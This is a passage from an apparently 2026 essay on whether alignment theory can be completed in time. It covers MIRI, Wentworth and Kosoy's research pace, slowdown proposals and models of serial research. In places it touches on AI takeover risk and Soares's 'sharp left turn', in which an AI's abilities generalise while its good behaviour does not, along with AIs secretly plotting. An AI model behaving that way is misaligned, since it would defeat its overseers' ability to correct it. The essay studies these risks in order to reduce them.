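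Amodei did not propose the delay to help agent foundations. An extra year may help a great deal with security, monitoring and the testing of current systems. It could also give governments time to arrange a longer halt. Plan A would need equipment to verify what happens inside data centres, which would take one to two years to develop. If AI can automate AI research in 2027, a short voluntary slowdown may be the only way to have that equipment ready in time.

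### Whether a slowdown would hold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Anthropic's behaviour shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that Amodei published his essay while METR was documenting the acceleration inside his company. This does not prove he was insincere, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, but it is a reason to want rules that bind every competitor.

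A treaty would need China's agreement. Plan A simply assumes that the American government makes good decisions, then tries to show that China would agree because it has similar fears about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The assumption about America is hard to accept because its president has rejected even a voluntary slowdown.

An agreement might also collapse. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent. The group later found that its model had underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research, so the country may need less time. Better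 chips and algorithms also make dangerous AI cheaper to build each year, and eventually a few hidden supercomputers would be enough to build it.

For these reasons, *Introducing Plan A* recommends using the time within a decade or two. In the first model in the table, theorists have only a 10 per cent chance of finishing in ten years. If human researchers take thirty years, they would therefore need a much more durable agreement than the one Plan A relies on.

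### Planning for short or long timelines

Researchers also have to decide which deadline to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the good a piece of work would do if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

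Many people argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are prepared for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought, a research organization, replies that later dates allow more time to learn and to build up money and staff. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by two to six. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It rates the 2045 scenario below the 2035 one, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

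In what it calls a rough note, Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work on takeover risk now should probably plan for the early scenario, and that funders should plan for one closer to 2035. It says the note's authors could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

The advice to plan for the early scenario assumes that the work produces results quickly, and a theory that takes seven years to develop won't help if the deadline is 2027. Suppose a theorist gives the 2027 scenario an 80 per cent chance and the 2035 scenario 20 per cent, and could switch to practical safety work that helps only in the 2027 scenario. Using Forethought's values, theory is the better choice if it would reduce the risk in 2035 by about three times as much as the practical work would in 2027. If a slowdown raised the chance of the 2035 scenario to 40 per cent, theory would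 only have to reduce the risk by about as much as the practical work.

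## How fast the current research programmes are moving

MIRI's argument that alignment theory will come too late has three premises: nobody yet understands nearly enough to align a smarter-than-human AI, researchers are making slow progress, and somebody will build such an AI soon. If all three are true, researchers will probably miss the deadline.

Few theorists dispute that much of the theory is missing. Kosoy and Wentworth both have long lists of unsolved problems. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away, in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, or about 2038, partly because one person answered 52 years. Even the later date would be too early for a theory that needs several more decades, so the pace of research matters a great deal.

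In its public statements, MIRI judges the pace of alignment research but gives little evidence for its judgement. In January 2024 it wrote that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress relative to what the problem requires, and that most researchers either worked on side issues or assumed the core difficulties away. MIRI knows its own record well, but that record includes years when it was doing less of this research. By its own account, it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and made no effort to enlarge its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022.

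### Soares's estimate of a century

In 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen approaches to aligning AI, most of them other people's. He asked whether each one dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In his analogy, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control once they had language and technology.

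Soares thought most of the plans missed this problem. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody had explained why truthfulness would survive the turn when other trained habits would not. As a test, he proposed the easier goal of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is far easier to define than truth because it is carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Even so, he thought people had basically no idea how to make a highly capable AI pursue that goal reliably.

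He counted Kosoy and Garrabrant among the few people working on the real difficulty. But at the previous decade's rate of progress, he expected research like theirs to take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He acknowledged that early breakthroughs might lead quickly to others, or that with fifty people on such work instead of three to six, one of them might find the crucial idea.

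Soares did not show how he arrived at his figure of a century. It implies that a decade of research completed about a tenth of the work that remained, and nobody can check that fraction without knowing how much work remained. He also admitted that he had invented most of the conversations in his review, had asked few of the researchers to check them, and had covered Kosoy's and Garrabrant's work especially briefly.

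In 2022 he was pessimistic mainly because so few people were working on the problem. He thought it was "normally hard" and predicted "death by problem not assailed". If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, he wrote, he would start to think the odds were favourable. If each approach independently had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 6 per cent with three approaches and 87 per cent with a hundred. His estimate of a century therefore supports MIRI's conclusion only if the field stays small or if adding people can't speed up the work.

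### Wentworth's predictions and results

Wentworth makes dated predictions about his own research and reports on his progress around the end of most years, so his programme is a better test of MIRI's claim about pace than general impressions of the field.

In the 2021 edition of *The Plan*, John Wentworth gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast put AGI only 10 to 15 years away. He expected to have a workable framework, with a roadmap and tools, within about five years. He also hoped to demonstrate, by mid-2022, efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions, so that engineers could use them to interpret neural networks.

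Wentworth expected to move faster than MIRI because he thought a general theory of agents would be easier to find, with much more data to check it against. In his view, MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with particular guarantees, and would have done better to study agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. For example, MIRI used formal systems that prove things about their successors to study agents that copy themselves. Wentworth saw the same problem as a starting point for a model of evolution. If the copies contain small errors, researchers can compare the model with how real organisms evolve.

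In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that he had privately expected the work to take eight years from the end of 2021, about three for the core concepts and five to make them work in practice. He thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected, but the algorithms were not ready. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and had basically failed. An experiment on a small image-generating network went better. Wentworth noted that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

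His main result, from 2023, was natural latents, the variables that meet the mediation and redundancy conditions. His earlier mathematics of abstraction applied only to infinitely large systems and handled approximation poorly. Natural latents removed both limits, as the 2023 edition of *The Plan* explains, but they did not yet cover abstraction where nothing is uncertain, as in pure mathematics.

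He and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. They looked for natural latents inside an image-generating network, hoping that a user could change one to, for example, move one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid flow, without notable results. The theory itself continued to advance, and in 2024 they worked out a version of natural latents for the idealized predictor on which AIXI is based.

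By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. Earlier that year, he and Lorell had estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and successful tests on real systems might give a similar boost.

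Wentworth thought at the time that AGI was either two to three years away or about ten, depending on whether the newest reasoning models would soon be able to improve themselves. If "on track" meant finishing in ten years, the plan would take 30 to 40 years at the 2024 pace, with 28 to 38 years of work remaining at the start of 2027.

| Dangerous system arrives at the end of | Years left from the start of 2027 | Speed-up needed |
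|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 14 to 19 times |
| 2032 | 6 | 4.7 to 6.3 times |
| 2034 | 8 | 3.5 to 4.8 times |
| 2047 | 21 | 1.3 to 1.8 times |

These numbers are rough because Wentworth's figure was a rough judgement. But on this reading, the plan would be late at its 2024 pace even if AGI arrived in 2047, the superforecasters' median date.

In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a major foothold and wrote that they now had to find the next one, but didn't know what it would look like. They best understand which information matters at a distance. Their Telephone Theorem shows that information must be approximately conserved to travel far through a system. In a gas, for example, energy is conserved while collisions scramble almost everything else. If the conserved information is also a natural latent, it includes all the information that travels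 far.

They understand much less about how to represent that information, or about the laws that connect large-scale quantities. In a gas, for example, the theory may pick out energy, volume and the number of particles as the quantities to track, but it helps little in finding the gas laws that relate them. They know even less about how a neural network comes to represent the structures in its environment. The hoped-for "grand theorem" depends on this, and they wrote that none of their tools yet addresses the core of the problem.

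Wentworth's original schedule had the core concepts in place by about the end of 2024, but a year later he was still looking for the next one. This is the best evidence for MIRI's claim about pace, because he set the schedule himself and had good reason to hope he would meet it.

A commenter on the 2025 edition also thought Wentworth was behind. The commenter recalled the estimate that Wentworth and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive, and could not see progress to match it. The commenter also thought Wentworth was making the mistake Francis Bacon criticized in philosophers, of leaping from a few particular cases to the most general principles. To the commenter, natural latents seemed to lump together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree".

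Another reader agreed, and guessed that 10,000 people in history had added at least as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth had and that most of the work was still to come. This reader thought looking for a formula for good concepts was like looking for a formula for a strong economy. The first commenter disagreed with ranking Wentworth's work so low, but admitted they hadn't followed it in detail since the summer of 2024.

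The replies to these comments were mostly about other matters, such as whether anyone could edit the goals of a mind. But Wentworth had answered a related question a year earlier, when a reader asked whether putting the theory into practice was proving harder than expected. He replied that it was about as hard as he had expected, and that he worried more that findings on today's networks might not apply to future ones. That worry is a reason to keep working on theory, but it doesn't explain why the core concepts are late.

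Researchers other than Wentworth and Lorell are also working on abstraction. Shallow Review lists Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a separate theory of concepts, and work by Garrabrant and colleagues on how different levels of description relate to each other. The field as a whole may therefore be moving faster than Wentworth's record suggests.

### What Kosoy still wants to prove

Kosoy's programme is at an earlier stage. The guarantee that she and Pathak proved in 2026 covers only a simple family of repeated choices. In the basic version of these problems, choosing one option today does not change what each option would lead to tomorrow, whereas almost everything an AI does in the real world changes its future circumstances. An alignment theory has to cover such an AI and also explain how it could identify its user and learn what that user values.

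The programme has had few people to do this work. Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher and received none. Slow progress under these conditions is weak evidence about how fast the same research could go with proper funding.

In 2026 Kosoy replied on behalf of CORAL to a critic who feared that the group would decide for itself that it had solved alignment and then try to build a superintelligence. She wrote that she does hope to build one, based on a design called computational superimitation or on something developed from it, but only once the theory is "much, much more developed".

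CORAL would also want extensive checks on the theory's assumptions. Researchers would reduce them to a simple core, work out their consequences in detail and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would then build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Even then, CORAL would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause, leaving no time to wait for stronger evidence.

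Kosoy gave no dates for any of this, so nobody can tell whether CORAL is ahead or behind. But her conditions leave a great deal to do, and several can't be met until others have been. For instance, the interpretability tools can't be built until the theory behind them is developed. CORAL also does not promise to wait for academic consensus, although it supports a global moratorium that would apply to its own work. If the deadline came early, CORAL might have to choose between using a theory it had not checked as thoroughly as it wanted and using none.

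### Why pace is hard to measure

Counting theorems does not show how many concepts are still missing. Suppose a programme has worked out two core concepts in five years and keeps up that rate. With the same published results, a complete theory would be five years away if it needs four concepts, 20 years away if it needs ten, and if it needs forty, 95 years away, which is close to Soares's estimate.

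Engineers in an established field already know what the main subproblems are, which approximations are safe and what they can ignore. Wentworth gave the example of people who put satellites into orbit. Alignment theorists don't have this knowledge, and much of their work is an attempt to get it.

Wentworth and Lorell's list of open problems can also grow as they work. They think they will probably need singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of all its possible settings, or something like it. Another researcher objected in the comments that the theory's basic version describes an ideal learner that considers every setting at once, while real training moves by small steps from one setting to the next.

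If a skill requires 1,000 internal parts that are useless until all of them are in place, training can find it only by luck, which takes roughly *e* to the power of 1,000*c* steps, where *c* is a constant that depends on the training method. If training can instead assemble the skill from useful pieces of at most 50 parts each, the number of steps is closer to *e* to the power of 50*c*. The researcher had not worked this out rigorously. But if the objection is right, one of the tools that Wentworth and Lorell rely on needs a substantial extension before it describes the networks they care about.

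Some results may also be correct but contribute little to the goal. Soares doubts the central hypothesis of natural abstraction, that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful to any mind. The commenter who thought Wentworth was behind schedule suspects that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them. If so, the theorems would still apply to gases and trees but help much less with human values.

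A better measure of pace is whether researchers achieve what they said they would, especially when the goal involves a working system. Wentworth did not reach his goals of this kind, the algorithms and the image editor. Soares's diamond test would be far more demanding. Wentworth's missed goals are much stronger evidence that his programme is behind schedule than they are for any estimate of the years remaining. Soares may be right about the century, but a field that needs only two or three more ideas could have the same record.

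### Whether unfinished theory already helps

David Manheim argued in 2023 that short timelines do not yet justify dismissing foundational research. He accepted that such research was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years. But he thought unfinished theory could help practical researchers in the meantime, because many of them study machine-learning problems that theorists had identified years earlier. He also said that foundational arguments had influenced policy, citing Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and discussions at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

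These examples show that theorists can be useful before they have a solution. But the examples mostly show the value of noticing a problem and explaining it clearly, rather than the value of a partly finished mathematical theory. Bostrom's book influenced people through arguments in ordinary prose. Manheim named no safety technique that came from a theorem, and described the connections as perhaps "more conceptual than direct". The image editor was an attempt to help more directly, and it failed.

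Manheim's other arguments depend less on these examples. Timelines may be long, or governments may gain time. Practical methods might also keep the first human-level systems under control for a decade or two, even if they would not work on superintelligence, giving theorists that time to continue. He added that mathematicians would not necessarily be as useful in machine learning, so moving them there might gain little. These arguments make a good case for continuing the research, and they are consistent with MIRI's view that the research will probably not be finished in time.

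He also considered foundational work low-risk because it contributes less to AI capabilities than most other safety research. One reader was less sure and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed likely to help people build more capable systems.

In 2021 Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy substantially only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, and would then build the best alignment method he could from whatever parts of the theory he understood. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, that point has come or is very close. He would have natural latents to work with, but not the efficient algorithms he had expected to apply to neural networks.

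## Serial work and the effect of larger research teams

Hiring more people to work on alignment theory helps with parallel work, which they can divide up and do at the same time, but not with serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. Four people can mark a pile of exam papers four times as fast as one, but they can't each take one year of a four-year mathematics degree and then pool what they know.

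Alignment researchers have argued since at least 2013 about how much of their work is serial.

### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, wondered whether slower growth would improve the odds of building "friendly AI" (FAI), his term at the time for aligned AI. He thought the most likely reason for failure was the problem's "total serial research depth", the number of years people would need to make discoveries that must come one after another. Those discoveries would lead to a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals.

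Unaligned AI seemed to him to need less serial work. Its builders could combine pieces from many separate teams, and they would also gain more from computing power. Economic growth funds more research on both alignment theory and unaligned AI, so it would help the builders of unaligned AI more than the theorists. He wrote that he would rather live in a world where unaligned AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up growth, though he did not suggest that anyone campaign for a recession.

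In a comment on the post, Wei Dai illustrated the worry with made-up numbers. In the example, unaligned AI takes 1,000 units of work and aligned AI takes 2,000. People currently do ten units a year towards unaligned AI and one towards aligned AI. With no economic growth, unaligned AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives after about 35.

In both cases, the theorists have done 100 of their 2,000 units when unaligned AI arrives. Growth doesn't change how much alignment work is done by then, but it removes 65 years in which people might have noticed the problem and changed course. If the work is serial, growth also harms alignment directly, because the theorists have only about a third of the time to complete the same chain of discoveries.

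Katja Grace replied that growth should make research less parallel. If the economy becomes more productive and the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a driverless car has more hours to think, and gets further before retiring and being replaced by someone who starts from nothing. Whether she or Yudkowsky is right depends on whether growth mainly saves researchers' time or mainly pays for more researchers.

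### Christiano's estimate and Yudkowsky's answer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, made the sharpest criticism. He thought the argument relied on five premises and did not see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of them. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

| Premise | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
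|---|---|
| Whether AI is aligned matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5 to 1, or 10 to 1 |
| Somebody will build this AI quite soon, and relevant research has begun | Not needed for the argument |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, combined with the next premise |
| The main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | Combined with the previous premise |
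| Slightly faster growth now has a noticeable effect on how parallel AI research is | 10 to 1 or better |

If five premises each have a one-half chance of being true, the whole argument has a 3 per cent chance of being right. Christiano put the chance below 1 per cent, while multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives between 51 and 66 per cent. Yudkowsky complained that a critic can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even something that has already happened, such as a Moon landing. Christiano replied that many things that happened really were unlikely beforehand.

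Christiano's 1 per cent was his estimate for the whole argument that slower growth is good, though people sometimes cite it as his estimate that alignment is a serial problem. Christiano and Yudkowsky were much closer on serial depth itself, although neither offered any measurements. Christiano allowed at most 50 per cent, while Yudkowsky's odds amount to 67 to 80 per cent for the two combined premises.

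Christiano also objected that extra people do not usually make a project less safe. The safety of a dam may depend on whether the engineers understand it before they build it, but nobody would conclude that a larger workforce is dangerous because someone might stumble on an improvised way to finish early. The comparison fits a single project under one management better than a race in which the people who understand the dam and the people building it work for different companies.

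Another commenter, owencb, doubted that serial work has to stay serial. Institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up such work, and new areas of mathematics have developed quickly as a result. A mathematician who trusts a published lemma can build on it without proving it again. This works best when researchers agree on what the questions are. One of Wentworth's theorems, for example, would save Kosoy little time if her programme didn't need it. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope of agreement on the questions in alignment.

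A commenter called Vaniver suspected that people overestimate how serial their own work is because they see its details, while other people's work looks like something a manager could hand out. As a test, Vaniver suggested asking researchers whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months or one for a year, and then asking them the same question about somebody in another field. A researcher who gives different answers should be able to explain why.

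Christiano seems to have kept his view. A reply to the online question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* points to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which he appears to reject the idea that safety research is less parallelizable.

### Soares's model

In 2022 Soares restated the argument so that it no longer depended on the economy. In his model, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought 1,800 people taking ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). The remaining 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a chain faster.

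If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers can finish with a year to spare. If somebody then brings AGI forward by two years, it arrives when all four chains still have a year to go. Hiring more researchers would not shorten the chains. The researchers would fail even if the person who brought AGI forward had also done all 900 person-years of parallel work for them.

Soares directed this argument at researchers who advance AI capabilities and defend their work by saying that it helps alignment more. In his model, gaining two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress can be a very bad trade, because the alignment progress is usually work that could be done in parallel, while the capabilities progress leaves less time for serial work.

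Hiring still has some value in the model. If all the researchers are competent and share the work perfectly, the time to finish depends on their number as follows.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 25 |

Doubling the team halves the time until the team reaches 40 people, after which adding people saves no time. Each chain takes 25 years from when someone starts it, so every year that one of the four chains is left untouched delays the field's finishing date by a year. That is a strong reason to hire someone for that chain now, even though a second person on it would not speed it up.

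Soares invented the numbers and called this a toy model, though he expects serial time to be a key resource. The most important number is the length of a chain. A 25-year chain that begins in 2027 would end in 2052, later than even the expert panel's median date for AGI, while a five-year chain would end in 2032.

### Why the chains might be long

Soares thinks research gets more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. He puts the study of an AI's thoughts with good transparency tools at the parallel end, because many people could make observations at the same time. He puts work that needs a theoretical understanding of minds or optimization at the serial end.

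Soares gives two reasons for expecting that work to take decades. One is that some advances seem to need one person to withdraw for several years and rebuild a subject from its foundations, as Einstein did for general relativity and Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. The other is that a field often grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. A new generation learns the framework well enough to see what is confusing about it, and is still young enough to invent another. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis, quantum physics and the mathematical study of mathematics, and quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die.

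If alignment needs three rounds of this, 25 years allows a little over eight years for each. Soares thought that was already fast.

His examples are all subjects that took a long time, and he doesn't compare them with subjects in which people found the right concepts quickly. Planck's remark also describes professions in which senior figures' opinions decide careers, and alignment theory is too small and too new to be one. Wentworth rejected MIRI's framing of the problem and started again from bacteria, cats and markets without having to wait for anyone at MIRI to retire. Even so, he didn't publish his plan until 2021, eight years after MIRI made agent foundations its focus. At that rate three rounds would take 24 years, although one case proves very little.

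A different objection is that serial progress on alignment may depend on progress in capabilities. If theorists can only form the next concept by studying a more advanced AI, then delaying that AI also delays the theory. An imaginary capabilities researcher in Soares's post makes a version of this point. She argues that alignment is harder without an artificial mind to examine, and that once one exists, the best scientists of the day will rush to work on it and do a great many researcher-years of work in a few calendar years.

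Soares doubts that the world would respond so sensibly. Even if it did, he argues, many new researchers would not help with three rounds of new concepts if only five years remained. His argument is convincing if the rounds have to happen after the AI exists and each takes years. It fails if seeing a real artificial mind would let people skip a round, as the telescope did for astronomers. Neither side can show which is more likely before such a mind exists.

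### When independent attempts help

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers with original ideas rarely speed up one another's work. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes are of no use to each other, Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them, and Kosoy's research overlaps with nobody else's. Occasionally one of these researchers finds a collaborator who sees the problem the same way. Soares thinks that with such a collaborator and good support, it may be possible to double a leading researcher's speed. Wentworth estimates that he gained more than this from working with Lorell, but nobody else has checked his estimate.

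On this view, each new person with an original programme makes a separate attempt at the whole problem. More attempts can still lead to an earlier solution, because only one has to work. How much earlier depends on how much the attempts vary in the time they take.

If every attempt takes exactly 25 years, twenty attempts take 25 years and the other nineteen people have gained nothing.

Now suppose each attempt still takes 25 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding at every moment, starting from the first day (an exponential distribution). Each attempt succeeds at a rate of 1/25 per year, so twenty together produce successes at a rate of 20/25, or 0.8 per year. Hiring enough researchers to run twenty attempts at once would then cut the average wait for the first success from 25 years to 1/0.8 = 1.25 years.

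But this version assumes that somebody could complete a theory of alignment in the first week. It also assumes that a theorist who has worked for twenty years is no closer to finishing than one who started this morning. Real attempts surely have some minimum length. With a minimum of *m* years, the same average of 25 and *n* attempts, the first success comes on average after

*m* + (25 − *m*)/*n* years.

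For a ten-year minimum and twenty attempts, this is 10 + 15/20, or 10.75 years. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds within six years, in time for a deadline at the end of 2032 if the attempts begin in 2027.

| Minimum length of an attempt | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts | Chance that one of twenty succeeds within six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
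| None | 25 years | 5 years | 1.25 years | 99% |
| 5 years | 25 years | 9 years | 6 years | 63% |
| 10 years | 25 years | 13 years | 10.75 years | 0% |
| 25 years | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years | 0% |

As more attempts run in parallel, the expected wait for the first success shrinks toward the minimum time an attempt can take. Two people may therefore agree that an attempt takes 25 years on average but disagree about whether hiring more researchers could get alignment theory solved in time, because they disagree about that minimum.

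The best available evidence on the minimum time this work needs comes from the theorists' plans, since people tend to plan for things going fairly well. Wentworth's private schedule was eight years, and he is behind it. If eight years is near the minimum, new programmes that start in 2027 will not be ready before about 2035, however many there are. Existing programmes have a head start, which is a reason to fund them as well as founding new ones.

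A commenter who discussed Soares's view reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. The value of research ideas may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most ideas are worth little and a few are worth an enormous amount. In a simulation the commenter once ran, the value of the best result from such a distribution rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. So a field can gain a great deal from pursuing different ideas in parallel. But the commenter agreed that Soares's point still holds if each idea needs a minimum amount of time to produce results.

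All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, but they may not be. If a hundred unrelated approaches each have a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. But suppose that all hundred rely on one assumption, which has an even chance of being wrong, and that they all fail if it is wrong. To keep its overall chance at 2 per cent, each approach must have a 4 per cent chance if the assumption is correct. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), or 49 per cent. A hundred researchers trained by the same three teachers may share such assumptions, so a funder who hires them may get far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

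### Returns to larger teams

Economists who study growth usually assume that adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, so they model its speed as the number of researchers raised to a power between zero and one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why. A company that doubles its labour, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything it did before twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more than one, because a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them simultaneously and combine the results.

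The power measures how well they can do this.

| Power | Speed with 100 times as many researchers | Researchers needed to go 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 5 times as many |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 9 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 25 times as many |
| 0.25 | 3 times | 625 times as many |

Wentworth's plan would have to move roughly five times faster to meet a deadline at the end of 2032. If speed grows with team size to the power of 0.5, a programme of two people would have to grow to fifty, which is expensive but possible. If the power is 0.25, it would need 1,250 people, and there may not be that many in the world who could do the work.

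This formula gives longer times than Soares's model for small teams and shorter times for very large ones. If one person would take 1,000 years and the power is 0.5, forty people would take 158 years, compared with 25 in Soares's model. But 10,000 people would take only ten years, which is impossible in his model. The formula has no minimum time, so it probably exaggerates what a huge team could do in a short time. An economist applying it to alignment theory would have to add a minimum.

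This model gives an exact version of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, which is 0.75 for capabilities and 0.5 for alignment. If both fields grow 16-fold, capabilities research goes 8 times as fast and alignment research 4 times as fast. The deadline arrives in an eighth of the time, so theorists finish half as much work before it as they would have without growth. If the powers are equal, growing both fields by the same factor makes no difference to how much they finish. If only the alignment field grows, they always finish more. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to worry about growth in AI research generally, but not a reason to avoid hiring theorists.

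The argument also depends on capabilities research being more parallel than alignment research, but capabilities researchers can't try everything at once either. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates this with an extreme case. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and some steps in those experiments must wait for others. These limits make the gap that Yudkowsky assumed smaller, but not necessarily zero. If Soares is right, a theorist may need years to develop a concept, much longer than the weeks an engineer may wait for a training run.

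### Person-years as a measure

Some people estimate the difficulty of alignment by adding up the labour it requires. The online essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with earlier projects in person-years and judges it harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its guess is that researchers have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work, which would leave four to nine times as much still to do. The essay is more hopeful than MIRI about the problem itself, partly because of what researchers have learned from language models, but still doubts that the field will finish in time.

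The United States got people to the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, largely by hiring on an enormous scale. The Apollo engineers could share out the work because earlier scientists had already done the serial part, including Newton's laws of motion, published in 1687. If alignment theorists are still looking for their equivalent of those laws, we can't infer much from Apollo's person-years about how soon they will find it. If language models have made such laws unnecessary, as more practical researchers hope, the comparison with Apollo is fair, and a crash programme might succeed.

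### How many people work on alignment theory

Most estimates of how many people do this work are guesses. Soares gives the lowest, three to six, and MIRI's commenter gives the highest, ten to twenty original thinkers.

With numbers like these, hiring more theorists would make the field much more likely to finish all four of Soares's chains, though each would still take at least 25 years. Not everyone who tries to finish a chain will be able to. If one theorist in ten can, and 40 theorists are split evenly among the four chains, each chain has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one capable person. The chance that all four do is only 18 per cent. With 200 theorists it is 98 per cent. This is the strongest argument for expansion on MIRI's own assumptions, and it becomes stronger if governments agree to a long halt.

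Two hundred theorists would cost a modest $40 million a year, going by the budget of Kosoy's group, which is about $200,000 a year for each of its two researchers.

Suitable people may be harder to find than funding. In the 2013 discussion, Wei Dai thought that the philosophical part of the problem, how to give an AI the right goals, would be harder than the technical part. He expected there to be plenty of technical talent to recruit later, but much less untapped philosophical talent. Newcomers also need years of training, often from the few people already doing the research. If each experienced theorist can train two newcomers at a time and the training takes three years, a field of 10 grows to 30 in three years and 90 in six. It passes 200 only in the ninth year, when it reaches 270 and the newest recruits are just starting their first attempts.

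Faster thinkers could shorten a chain of steps that must be done in order, which extra colleagues can't do. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano now expects AI to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, which could soon produce billions of agents that think much faster than people.

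## Whether AI mathematics speeds up alignment theory

Soares's 25-year chains assume that people do the thinking. If AI can take each step many times faster, theorists could finish a chain in a few years without changing the order of the steps. This possibility became much harder to dismiss during 2026, when AI began proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, thought AI systems had risen within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to roughly that of a top researcher.

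How much AI mathematics speeds up alignment theory depends on how theorists spend their time. Proving theorems is only part of their work, and it is the part for which there is good evidence about what AI can do.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

A group of mathematicians set up the First Proof project to test whether AI can solve research problems on its own. The problems come from their own work, and they have not yet put the solutions online, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February. Two public models, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI believed a model it was still training had solved at least six. However, human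 experts had worked with the model, and other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six proofs.

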